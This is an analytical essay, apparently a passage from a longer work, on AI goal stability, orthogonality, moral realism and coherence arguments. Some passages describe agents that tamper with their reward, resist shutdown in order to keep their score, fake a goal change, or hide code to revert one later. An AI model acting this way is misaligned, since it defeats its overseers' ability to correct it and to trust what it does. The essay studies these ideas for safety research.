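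Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his proof assumed that the agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected value. The 2016 proof removes that assumption. Even an agent that breaks ties at random will not make a change that harms its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, since that is what their value function measures. The cases in which agents fail to keep their goals add more to the informal argument. To preserve its goal, an agent has to foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour and score that future by its present goal. A superintelligence would presumably have the foresight, but its design determines which goal it uses to score the future, and a hedonistic agent could plan just as cleverly as a realistic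 one. Everitt and colleagues see a particular danger of building hedonistic agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because designers often set such systems to maximise whatever utility they register at each step.

This doesn't help the critics much. A hedonistic paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips only because it had found an easier way to get a high score, not because it had concluded that paperclips lack value. It might then not care about being switched off. In the worst case described in the paper, it would care only about surviving so that it could keep enjoying its score, which could make it very hard to stop.

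Under the theorem, a realistic chess agent won't rewrite its own goal, but it might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out a world in which other agents can see its goal and react to it.

### When a different goal gets better results

In the steel example, the paperclip agent had an 80% chance of winning a fight, which made fighting worth 70 clips. A 75–25 split would have suited both sides better. Suppose the rival refuses the split because it expects the paperclip agent to take its share and then attack anyway. The paperclip agent could solve this by visibly rewriting its goal so that breaking an agreement counts as an enormous loss. The rival could then accept, and the paperclip agent would get 75 clips instead of 70, a gain of five by the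 standard of its old goal.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explore many cases of this kind and argue that an agent should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its current goal. This will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that those others can at least partly observe its goal.

An agent can't always do equally well by behaving as the new goal requires while secretly keeping the old one, because others are reacting to the goal itself. The rival in the steel example wants to know what the agent will do after it has the steel, and good behaviour up to that point doesn't settle this. Miller and colleagues agree that a convincing pretence would be even better for the agent than a real change, so they expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also imagine an agent that really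 changes its goal but hides a virus near its code to change it back later. The changed agent wouldn't want this, and would have to use resources to search for traps its past self may have left.

Some of the proposed goal changes are quite odd. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that rewrites its goal so that any share under $80 would be dreadful will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips, as its original goal required.

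Becoming unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the defender can't lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, so it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker can't rely on anything it says and always raids the fields. With a loss of 100 for the castle and 20 for the crops, the defender loses an average of 50 in the first case and 20 in the second.

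Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it encounters. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal.

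Häggström notes that the ultimatum works on agents that follow either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not on one that follows the newer and more controversial functional decision theory. When such an agent chooses a method for making decisions, it considers how others will respond to that method. If the kidnapper can foresee that the agent will refuse, it gains nothing by making the threat and may not make it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could get similar protection by rewriting its goal in advance so that it would hate giving in to blackmail. The agent would then be changing its goal in order to serve the old one.

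An agent can approve each of a series of goal changes by the goal it has at the time and still end up defeating its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to build trust both adopt a new goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that fighting would leave the world with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and that giving in would leave it with 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 300 = 150. The former paperclip maximiser therefore agrees to adopt a goal that opposes paperclips, and the world ends up with none.

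An agent that foresaw this could add a clause to its new goal forbidding any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. But its partner, the thumbtack maximiser, wants an ally whose interest in thumbtacks will last, so it would then have less reason to trust the agent. How far an agent's goal can drift this way depends on the terms its partners will accept.

These cases show that a rational agent may give up a simple goal, and that more intelligent agents, who understand game theory better, may do so in different ways from less intelligent ones. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of orthogonality, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They still accept that almost any such pair is possible in some environment or other, and they say their analysis does not weaken the case that advanced AI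 is dangerous. None of their agents decides that paperclips are worthless, and an agent with no serious rivals would have little reason to change at all. Critics of the fixed-goal model therefore need a reason for change that would apply even to a superintelligence without serious rivals.

Bostrom lists some exceptions that don't require rivals. If an agent's final goal includes becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, then changing its other goals is part of pursuing that one. An agent may also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Neither exception gives a pure paperclip maximiser much reason to change its goal, which doesn't include becoming compassionate and takes up very little memory.

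### When the agent is unsure what its goal is

In all these cases the agent knows exactly what it wants. Suppose instead that it is 60% sure its goal is A and 40% sure it is B. Acting on A immediately scores 100 points if A is correct and none if it is wrong, for an expected 60. If the agent first uses 10 points' worth of effort to find out which goal is correct, it scores 90 either way. An optimiser should therefore study its goal before acting. It should stop studying once it is more than 90% sure, because acting immediately then has an expected score above 90.

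The benefit of examining a goal is an ordinary case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which Bostrom describes as the difference between what the best decisions would achieve with the information and without it. In formal models that assume agents don't want knowledge for its own sake and can't read each other's minds, this value is never negative, and it is zero when the information could not affect any decision. The critics are therefore right that an optimiser can have good reason to think hard about its goal. A paperclip maximiser might benefit from doing so if it suspects its designers meant something else and wants to do what they meant, but not if it is certain of its goal.

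The proviso is important because being unsure which of two goals is correct is different from wanting a mixture of them. Suppose an agent's present utility function gives 0.6 for each point of A and 0.4 for each point of B. If it pursues A immediately, it gets 100 points of A, worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Its designers, however, want it to study first and then adopt whichever goal the study supports. That gives it a 0.6 chance of 90 points of A, worth 54 to it now, and a 0.4 chance of 90 points of B, worth 36. The expected value of studying is 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 36 = 46.8, so the agent would rather not study.

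Everitt and colleagues mention this problem as a weakness of their realistic agents. If learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. To avoid this, designers have to give the system a fixed aim of finding the correct goal and let it discover the details. It can then revise its idea of what it should do quite drastically, but not this aim, and the designers still have to specify what "correct" means.

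### When the goal no longer makes sense

An agent may also learn something that causes an ontology shift, a change in its basic picture of the world that leaves the terms of its old goal without a clear meaning. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its picture of the world.

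The goal-preservation argument can't be applied directly here, because it requires the agent to judge each option by its old goal, and the old utility function assigns no values to the situations the agent now believes in. The agent has to translate the goal before it can judge any option, so it can't use the old goal to choose between translations.

De Blanc proposes a method for doing this and tests it on a toy example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the cell at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The method looks for a map *φ* that gives, for each new cell *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old cell *o*. The new utility function is then

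$$U_{new}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\, U_{old}(o)$$

A program chooses the map by searching for translations in both directions that let either picture of the corridor predict, as accurately as possible, what would happen in the other. The best map from ten runs matched the two cells at each end of the new corridor with the two at each end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as most people would expect.

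Suppose the agent on the same map had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The translated goal would give 1 point for that cell, 0.503 for the new middle cell, and nothing for the others. The agent would now put some value on standing in a place it didn't know existed, and it couldn't tell from its original goal whether this was right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a fixed number of states, and is impractical for large ones.

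Sometimes no good translation exists. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then learns that there is no heaven. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) discusses a related difficulty, which he names after the physicist Max Tegmark.

Designers can avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI's goal, for example, is just to receive rewards. But de Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for what they care about, which the agent may try to manipulate.

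A superintelligence would probably still recognise a paperclip after revising its understanding of physics, just as people still recognised chairs after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Borderline cases would be harder. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will look for whatever counts as a paperclip and takes the fewest resources to make, so it matters a great deal whether a clip a few molecules long counts, or a simulated one. As the agent discovers new kinds of things it could make, its original goal may not settle such questions. It could end up pursuing something that its designers, and perhaps its earlier self, would not have recognised. But nothing in this process pushes the goal towards human welfare, so a maximiser that settled on simulated paperclips would still have no reason to spare the people using the computers.

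### Do beliefs and goals separate cleanly?

Ontology shifts suggest that learning about the world and choosing what to value might not be separate activities. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) makes this a general objection to orthogonality, the view that goals vary freely with intelligence. Taylor argues that minds have "oblique" parts that mix values and beliefs, and don't tend to divide into values that intelligence leaves alone and beliefs that it improves. She also rejects the view, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

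In the expected-utility formula, an agent's beliefs can be hard to separate from its values. Suppose one agent thinks rain is 50% likely and values a paperclip twice as much if it rains, while a second thinks rain is two-thirds likely and values all paperclips equally. Each has to choose between machines that make *r* clips in the rain and *d* clips when it is dry. For the first agent, a machine is worth 0.5 × 2*r* + 0.5 × *d*, or *r* + 0.5*d*. For the second, it is worth two-thirds of *r* plus one-third of *d*, which is exactly two-thirds of the first agent's figure, so they always prefer the same machine. They will go on agreeing if both revise their probabilities correctly in response to the same weather reports. Nobody could tell from these choices whether an agent thinks rain is more likely or values paperclips more when it rains.

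This shows only that an observer can't always separate beliefs from values. The agent's code might still store them separately. AIXI's reward is separate from its model of the world, and Taylor's thesis doesn't show that such a design is impossible. The thesis is about how minds tend to be, so it bears more on the default claim than on the possibility claim. If Taylor is right, we should expect a system's values to shift somewhat as it becomes more intelligent, even if nobody tries to change them. In a comment on the post, Taylor says that an agent's values need translating as its picture of the world changes, and that the translation differs from the original.

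Defenders of orthogonality reply that the agent will reinterpret its goal as faithfully as it can. This is a reasonable answer where one translation is clearly the best, as with the right-hand end of the corridor. It is less convincing where several translations are equally faithful, as with the middle cell, because the agent then needs a basis for choosing that its old goal doesn't provide.

Critics should be cautious for the same reason that Taylor rejects convergence on a single goal. The standard mathematical theories of ideal agents leave open, among other things, an agent's utility function and its initial beliefs about matters it can never test. Two perfectly rational agents could differ on these and never agree. A superintelligence with oblique values might therefore abandon paperclips for another goal that gives no more weight to human interests.

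### Building in a rule for change

Some AI researchers aim to manage goal change instead of preventing it. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects advanced systems to rewrite themselves repeatedly, including their goals. He doubts that fixed rules or locked code would remain effective, since the rest of the system could get around them or persuade people to remove them. He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

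One of his metagoals tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the one before. If *G(t)* stands for its goals at time *t*, and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, the rule is

$$d(G(t+N),\, G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\, G(t-N))$$

where *N* is the time between comparisons and *c* is a number below 1. If the first change has a size of 8 and *c* is 0.5, the next is smaller than 4, the one after that is smaller than 2, and so on. Added together, all the changes come to less than 16. In practice, Goertzel expects random influences to keep disturbing the system, so its goals would settle into small fluctuations and never stop changing completely.

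The rule makes the goals settle, but it doesn't determine where. With *c* at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same first change of 8 could lead to a total of nearly 80. The system compares its goals only with their recent versions, so it could follow the rule perfectly and still end up far from what its designers intended. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how large the early changes are and on whether *d* measures the differences people care about.

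Goertzel also describes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let goals keep changing as long as they don't change too fast. This would suit a system that has to adapt to a changing world, but a system allowed to move its goals by 1 unit a year could move them by 100 in a century. Each year's version might approve the next step, even if the original would have rejected the end result. The former paperclip maximiser in the thumbtack alliance had the same problem after only two steps.

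Goertzel says he has only sketched his proofs, and he lists seven ways the main argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence on the system's behaviour, rare shocks might cause large jumps, or the system might gradually learn to work around the metagoal. In more elaborate versions, the system may also rewrite the metagoal and even the measure *d*, provided that these changes shrink too. His proposal is best read as a research plan, not as evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. It does describe a capable agent that neither holds rigidly to its goal nor drops it at random. Such an agent may need many extra mechanisms, whereas the agents in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues keep their goals simply because of how they score the future.

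### Is the argument circular?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile than making paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim, and then pursuing that. He later admitted that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it", since it takes stable final goals for granted.

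The circularity does little to weaken the claim that a highly intelligent agent with a trivial goal could exist. To support that claim, defenders can stipulate the agent's goal and then check whether a contradiction follows. Everitt and colleagues did roughly this with their realistic agent and found no contradiction.

It weakens the default claim much more. Two machines could each make a million paperclips, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other with the goal of making paperclips until it finds something worthier. They would behave identically until the second machine found its worthier aim. Häggström's reply lets us identify which machine we had only after the change. Miller and colleagues argue similarly that if an agent tampers with its internal score, we were mistaken about its final goal, which was the score all along. This may well be true, but it means that we can't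 infer a system's final goal from its behaviour before it finds a worthier aim or a chance to tamper with its score.

The goal-preservation argument applies to both machines, so we can't use it to predict which one we are likely to get. If the second machine turned into the first, it would miss any worthier aim that came along, which would be a loss by its own standard. It therefore has a reason to protect its willingness to change. The critics' reflective superintelligence can be just as stable as the paperclip maximiser if someone manages to build it with a standard of worth that it can apply.

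The argument also assumes that the agent judges its goals by a single standard. Goertzel instead draws on what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusts each in the light of the others until they fit together. No single principle stays fixed while the person judges the rest. This at least begins to answer the question Müller and Cannon could not answer: how an agent could judge its goals without one goal that never changes.

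An AI system with several commitments could use some of them to criticise others. Suppose it wants to make paperclips, keep its promises, and have the approval of the people it works for. The second and third commitments might lead it to decide to make far fewer paperclips. A defender of the optimiser model could combine all three into one large utility function and call that the fixed goal. But the system would need to have settled how much each commitment counts against the others, and it may not have done so before it starts to reflect. A pure paperclip maximiser could not reflect in this way, because it has no other commitment with which to criticise its goal.

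## Would a superintelligence discover moral reasons and act on them?

If some things are wrong whatever anybody wants, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could discover that killing people to make them is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem, and stop. This is the critics' most promising argument that reflection could lead a machine to a better goal, because it would apply even if the machine had no rivals and no doubts about what it wanted.

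In an early reply, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether a more intelligent machine might have practical reasons to treat people well, might keep kind dispositions it already had, or might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged for it. Those who appeal to moral truth try to show that a machine would come to value human welfare without this.

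### Three conditions

According to Häggström, the appeal succeeds only if three contested philosophical views are all true. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. Knowability, which he calls "moral cognitivism", holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Moral internalism, in the strong form required here, holds that any such agent that knows what is right will act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

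If moral realism is false, a superintelligence has no moral truths to discover, only facts about what various people happen to value. If moral truths do exist, it might be unable to find them, or it might find them and not be motivated by them. In either case it would keep pursuing its original goal, such as making paperclips.

Häggström concedes that if all three conditions hold, most of his defence of the fixed-goal model fails, and we should expect a paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, he treated moral realism as one of four challenges to the model and found the criticisms far from conclusive.

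### Could it find out what is right?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, compares moral facts with mathematical ones. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. These facts are not about physical objects it could observe. If it can grasp them by reasoning, he argues, it would be odd for a mind far better than ours to be unable to grasp moral facts too. He adds that evolution shaped people to breed but gave them a general ability to reason, which they then used for ethics.

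The comparison with mathematics is weak because a machine with false beliefs about calculus will build things that fall down, which gives it a reason to correct them, while a false belief about ethics need not stop a paperclip maximiser from making as many paperclips. Mathematical mistakes also tend to produce contradictions, whereas a false moral outlook may be consistent. A reader of the essay made this last point by comparing possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning leads a thinker towards a nearby centre, where beliefs fit together better, but nothing shows which centre is true. The blogger answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths, as well as making existing beliefs fit together. If he is wrong, extra intelligence may only make a machine's mistaken morality more consistent.

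Evolution may also count against moral knowledge. If our ancestors' moral beliefs spread because they helped people survive and reproduce, it would be something of a coincidence if they were also true. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments make it harder even to state the problem of giving AI the right values. A machine that learned its ethics from human writing could inherit any errors that evolution caused in our moral beliefs.

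### Would the knowledge move it?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. Believing that a bridge is unsafe keeps you off it only if you want to stay alive. On this view, a machine could come to believe that killing is wrong without changing its behaviour, unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong.

Bostrom draws support from Hume but says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on him. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it contains nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them. He argues that an agent could still be superb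 at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires.

The online essay *The domain of orthogonality* objects that this exception is narrower than it looks. A machine whose plans harmed people would need to predict what they would do, because they would fight back. It would do this badly if it couldn't understand morality, since people's moral beliefs affect their actions. So if understanding morality is enough to motivate an agent, a machine able to outwit us would also be moved to spare us. The essay acknowledges that the machine might not need to predict people if they wouldn't notice its plan until too late, or if it were already so powerful that their resistance made no difference.

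A larger gap is that, to predict people, a machine needs to know what they *believe* is right, which may differ from what is right. A diplomat can foresee how a devout government will react to blasphemy without an opinion on whether God exists.

Both sides appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though he knows how much Tuesday will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bentham's Bulldog infers that a truly rational machine would drop such preferences, and would drop the goal of making paperclips for the same reason. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could be excellent at planning. I find no factual error in the man's thinking that greater intelligence would correct, which favours Bostrom's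 reading.

Even the strong form of internalism may not show that a superintelligence would act morally. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a forecast of what studying ethics will do to a mind. For example, a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that the professor's remarks about right and wrong express genuine moral judgements. In the same way, they would say that a machine which calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but the machine would still have killed everyone.

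Many internalists hold a weaker view, for example that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal, or that other motives can outweigh the motivation these judgements provide. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be the stronger motive.

Under Dung's reply, Häggström's three conditions still apply but are harder to meet together. If real moral knowledge includes being motivated by it, then a machine without that motivation lacks moral knowledge, even if it would do well in an ethics exam. The critic then has to show that great intelligence leads to this motivating kind of knowledge, which is close to the original question of whether such intelligence leads to good goals.

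### How likely are all three?

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% favoured internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that somebody can judge an act wrong and be unmoved. The survey had no question on whether moral truths can be known, but Dung says scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

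Multiplying these percentages would be a mistake, because the views are not independent. Dung notes that moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the first condition makes the last one less likely. The right calculation uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(R) \times P(K \mid R) \times P(M \mid R, K)$$

Here *R* means that moral realism is true, *K* that the machine discovers the moral truth, and *M* that it acts on that truth. *P(K | R)* is the probability that the machine discovers the moral truth if moral realism is true, and *P(M | R, K)* is the probability that it acts on that truth given both *R* and *K*.

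Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 60%, 70% and 40%. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17%. Even if each step had a probability of 90%, the chance of all three would be about 73%, leaving a 27% chance that the argument fails.

Häggström concludes that the possibility that all three are true lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. Bentham's Bulldog is far more sympathetic to moral realism, which he thinks is 85% likely, but he gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds and is still very worried about AI.

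### Ethics from an unclear goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that a superintelligence could be ethical without assuming moral realism. He begins by pointing out that goals are vague. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether a bent wire still counts as a paperclip once all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into more wire. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

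It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, a problem Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the machine make its beliefs, its plans and its understanding of the goal cohere, much as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

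His argument from coherence to ethics starts with an agent's relation to its own future. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who, like Parfit's imaginary man, is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent has to co-operate with its future selves instead of working against them.

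Software can copy and divide itself, which blurs the line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that carries on its projects. Petersen argues that the line between the machine and its designers is blurred in the same way. The machine is their successor, so their aims help determine its goal. Those aims are entangled with other people's. Even if a mad scientist built the machine to take revenge on her first boss, it would have to make sense of her wishes alongside everyone else's. Petersen thinks that seeking coherence among all these goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

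The step from successors to predecessors is the hardest to accept. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will carry those goals out, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Children often know what their parents hoped for and choose something else without being incoherent. The step is more plausible for a machine that is unsure what its goal is and already treats its designers' intentions as evidence of that goal. Petersen recognises that coherence alone is not enough to make an agent moral, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

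Petersen also exempts goals so simple that a machine need not learn them. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, and that goal could drive a superintelligence, his argument would give no reason to expect the machine to be ethical. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and says he is playing devil's advocate.

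### A morality that does not favour us

A machine that discovered the true morality and acted on it might still kill everyone. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If this view is correct, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so a machine acting on these reasons would use our atoms to make hedonium.

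Müller and Cannon say that if human extinction were ethically best, we should probably not call it a risk. Dung similarly thinks we probably ought not to resist it in that case. They may be right about what ought to happen, but their view offers little reassurance to people who hoped that a moral machine would keep them alive.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and people keep the Milky Way. About a hundred billion other galaxies would be converted, so on a simple count people would keep roughly one part in a hundred billion. A strict hedonistic utilitarian would refuse to give up even that much. The compromise is therefore possible only if designers can choose the machine's values, which they could not do if every superintelligence discovered the true morality and obeyed it.

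### Where revised goals might settle

If reflection changes a machine's goal, the outcome depends on where the changes stop. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that the machine could end up with almost any goal if orthogonality holds, but only one if the three moral conditions hold. A middle position allows a limited number of final goals. Häggström adds that the goal might keep changing forever, and that even a true morality could allow several final goals if it sometimes ranked different actions equally.

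In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligences are very unlikely to converge on a small set of goals. If the convergence claim were true, designers who wanted a machine to keep a different goal would fail even if they foresaw the problem and tried to prevent it. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. Somebody could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal, which would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. The combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal.

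This is a strong argument against the claim that *every* superintelligence must end up with one of a few goals. It is weaker against the claim that machines tend to do so when their designers leave them free to revise their goals. Such machines might be the most common kind if designers can't control goals precisely.

A small invented model shows what would then matter. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a machine gives to human welfare as against paperclips, and suppose that each round of reflection changes it according to the rule

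$$x_{new} = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

A machine that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.648, then to about 0.716, and eventually approaches 1. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.352, then to about 0.284, and approaches 0. In this model, every starting point above 0.5 leads to a concern for human welfare alone, and every one below it leads to a concern for paperclips alone. Two machines that started at 0.49 and 0.51 would therefore develop opposite goals, despite being almost indistinguishable at first. A pure paperclip maximiser starts at 0 and would stay there. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a particular end point its basin of attraction, and designers would have to start the machine in a good one.

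## Must a competent agent behave like a utility maximiser?

The machine in that model always has a definite trade-off between human welfare and paperclips, even while reflection is changing it. A real mind might favour welfare on some occasions and paperclips on others with no consistent pattern, or have no settled view of how the two compare. It would then have no single goal to keep or revise. Defenders of the fixed-goal model have a formal reason to expect a powerful AI to be more consistent, known as the coherence argument. They argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off for certain, and that a highly capable agent would avoid such losses, so it must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro put forward an early version of this argument, and Yudkowsky later developed it.

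### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematics goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. It describes an agent by its preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Leaving your umbrella at home might be a lottery with a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when offered both. Writing A ≻ B for this, the theorem uses four axioms:

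- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them, or it is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
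- *Independence.* If A ≻ B, then adding the same chance of some third thing C to both sides doesn't reverse the preference. In symbols, for any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1,

$$pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem because it shows when numbers can represent a set of preferences.

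To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then carrots. We assign an apple a utility of 1 and a carrot a utility of 0. Then we offer the agent either a banana or a gamble that pays an apple with probability *p* and a carrot otherwise. It will take the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and the banana when *p* is close to 0. If it is indifferent at 70%, a banana has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that this point exists, completeness ensures that the agent has an answer for every gamble, and the other two axioms prevent its answers from conflicting. We can then predict choices we haven't seen. For example, the agent will prefer a banana to an even chance of an apple or a carrot, because that gamble has an expected utility of 0.5.

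The agent need not do any of these calculations, because the theorem is about what it chooses and allows any internal process that produces the right choices.

The theorem also contains nothing about losses or competence. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley found that none of the results usually cited by writers on AI safety proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Leonard Savage's theorem works like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not what it wants. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Defenders therefore have to rely on money pumps to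 argue that a competent agent would satisfy the axioms.

### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one unit for the exchange. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and one unit, and it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and one unit, and finally A for B and one unit. The agent accepts both times because it prefers what it is getting. It now has A again and is three units poorer. Over a hundred rounds, it would be certain to lose 300 units.

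A similar trick works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose it prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It holds a ticket that gives A on heads and C on tails, and it pays one unit to exchange this for one that gives B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands heads, it pays another unit to exchange B for A. It ends up with what its original ticket would have given it, less two units on heads or one on tails.

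An agent that foresaw the whole series of trades could refuse the first one, so philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents with foresight too. Even the best of these depend on assumptions about how the agent plans, which is why Thornley insists that their conclusions are not theorems.

Bales argues that the coherence argument depends on three claims. There must be a money pump for every axiom, advanced AI must be immune to money pumps, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility must help us predict what it will do. He argues that each fails as stated, but looks for a weaker version that could survive.

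### The axiom without a money pump

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be the same as A but one penny poorer, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. It will then pay the penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and will pay the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a trillion, even though the benefit shrinks towards nothing as the risk gets smaller.

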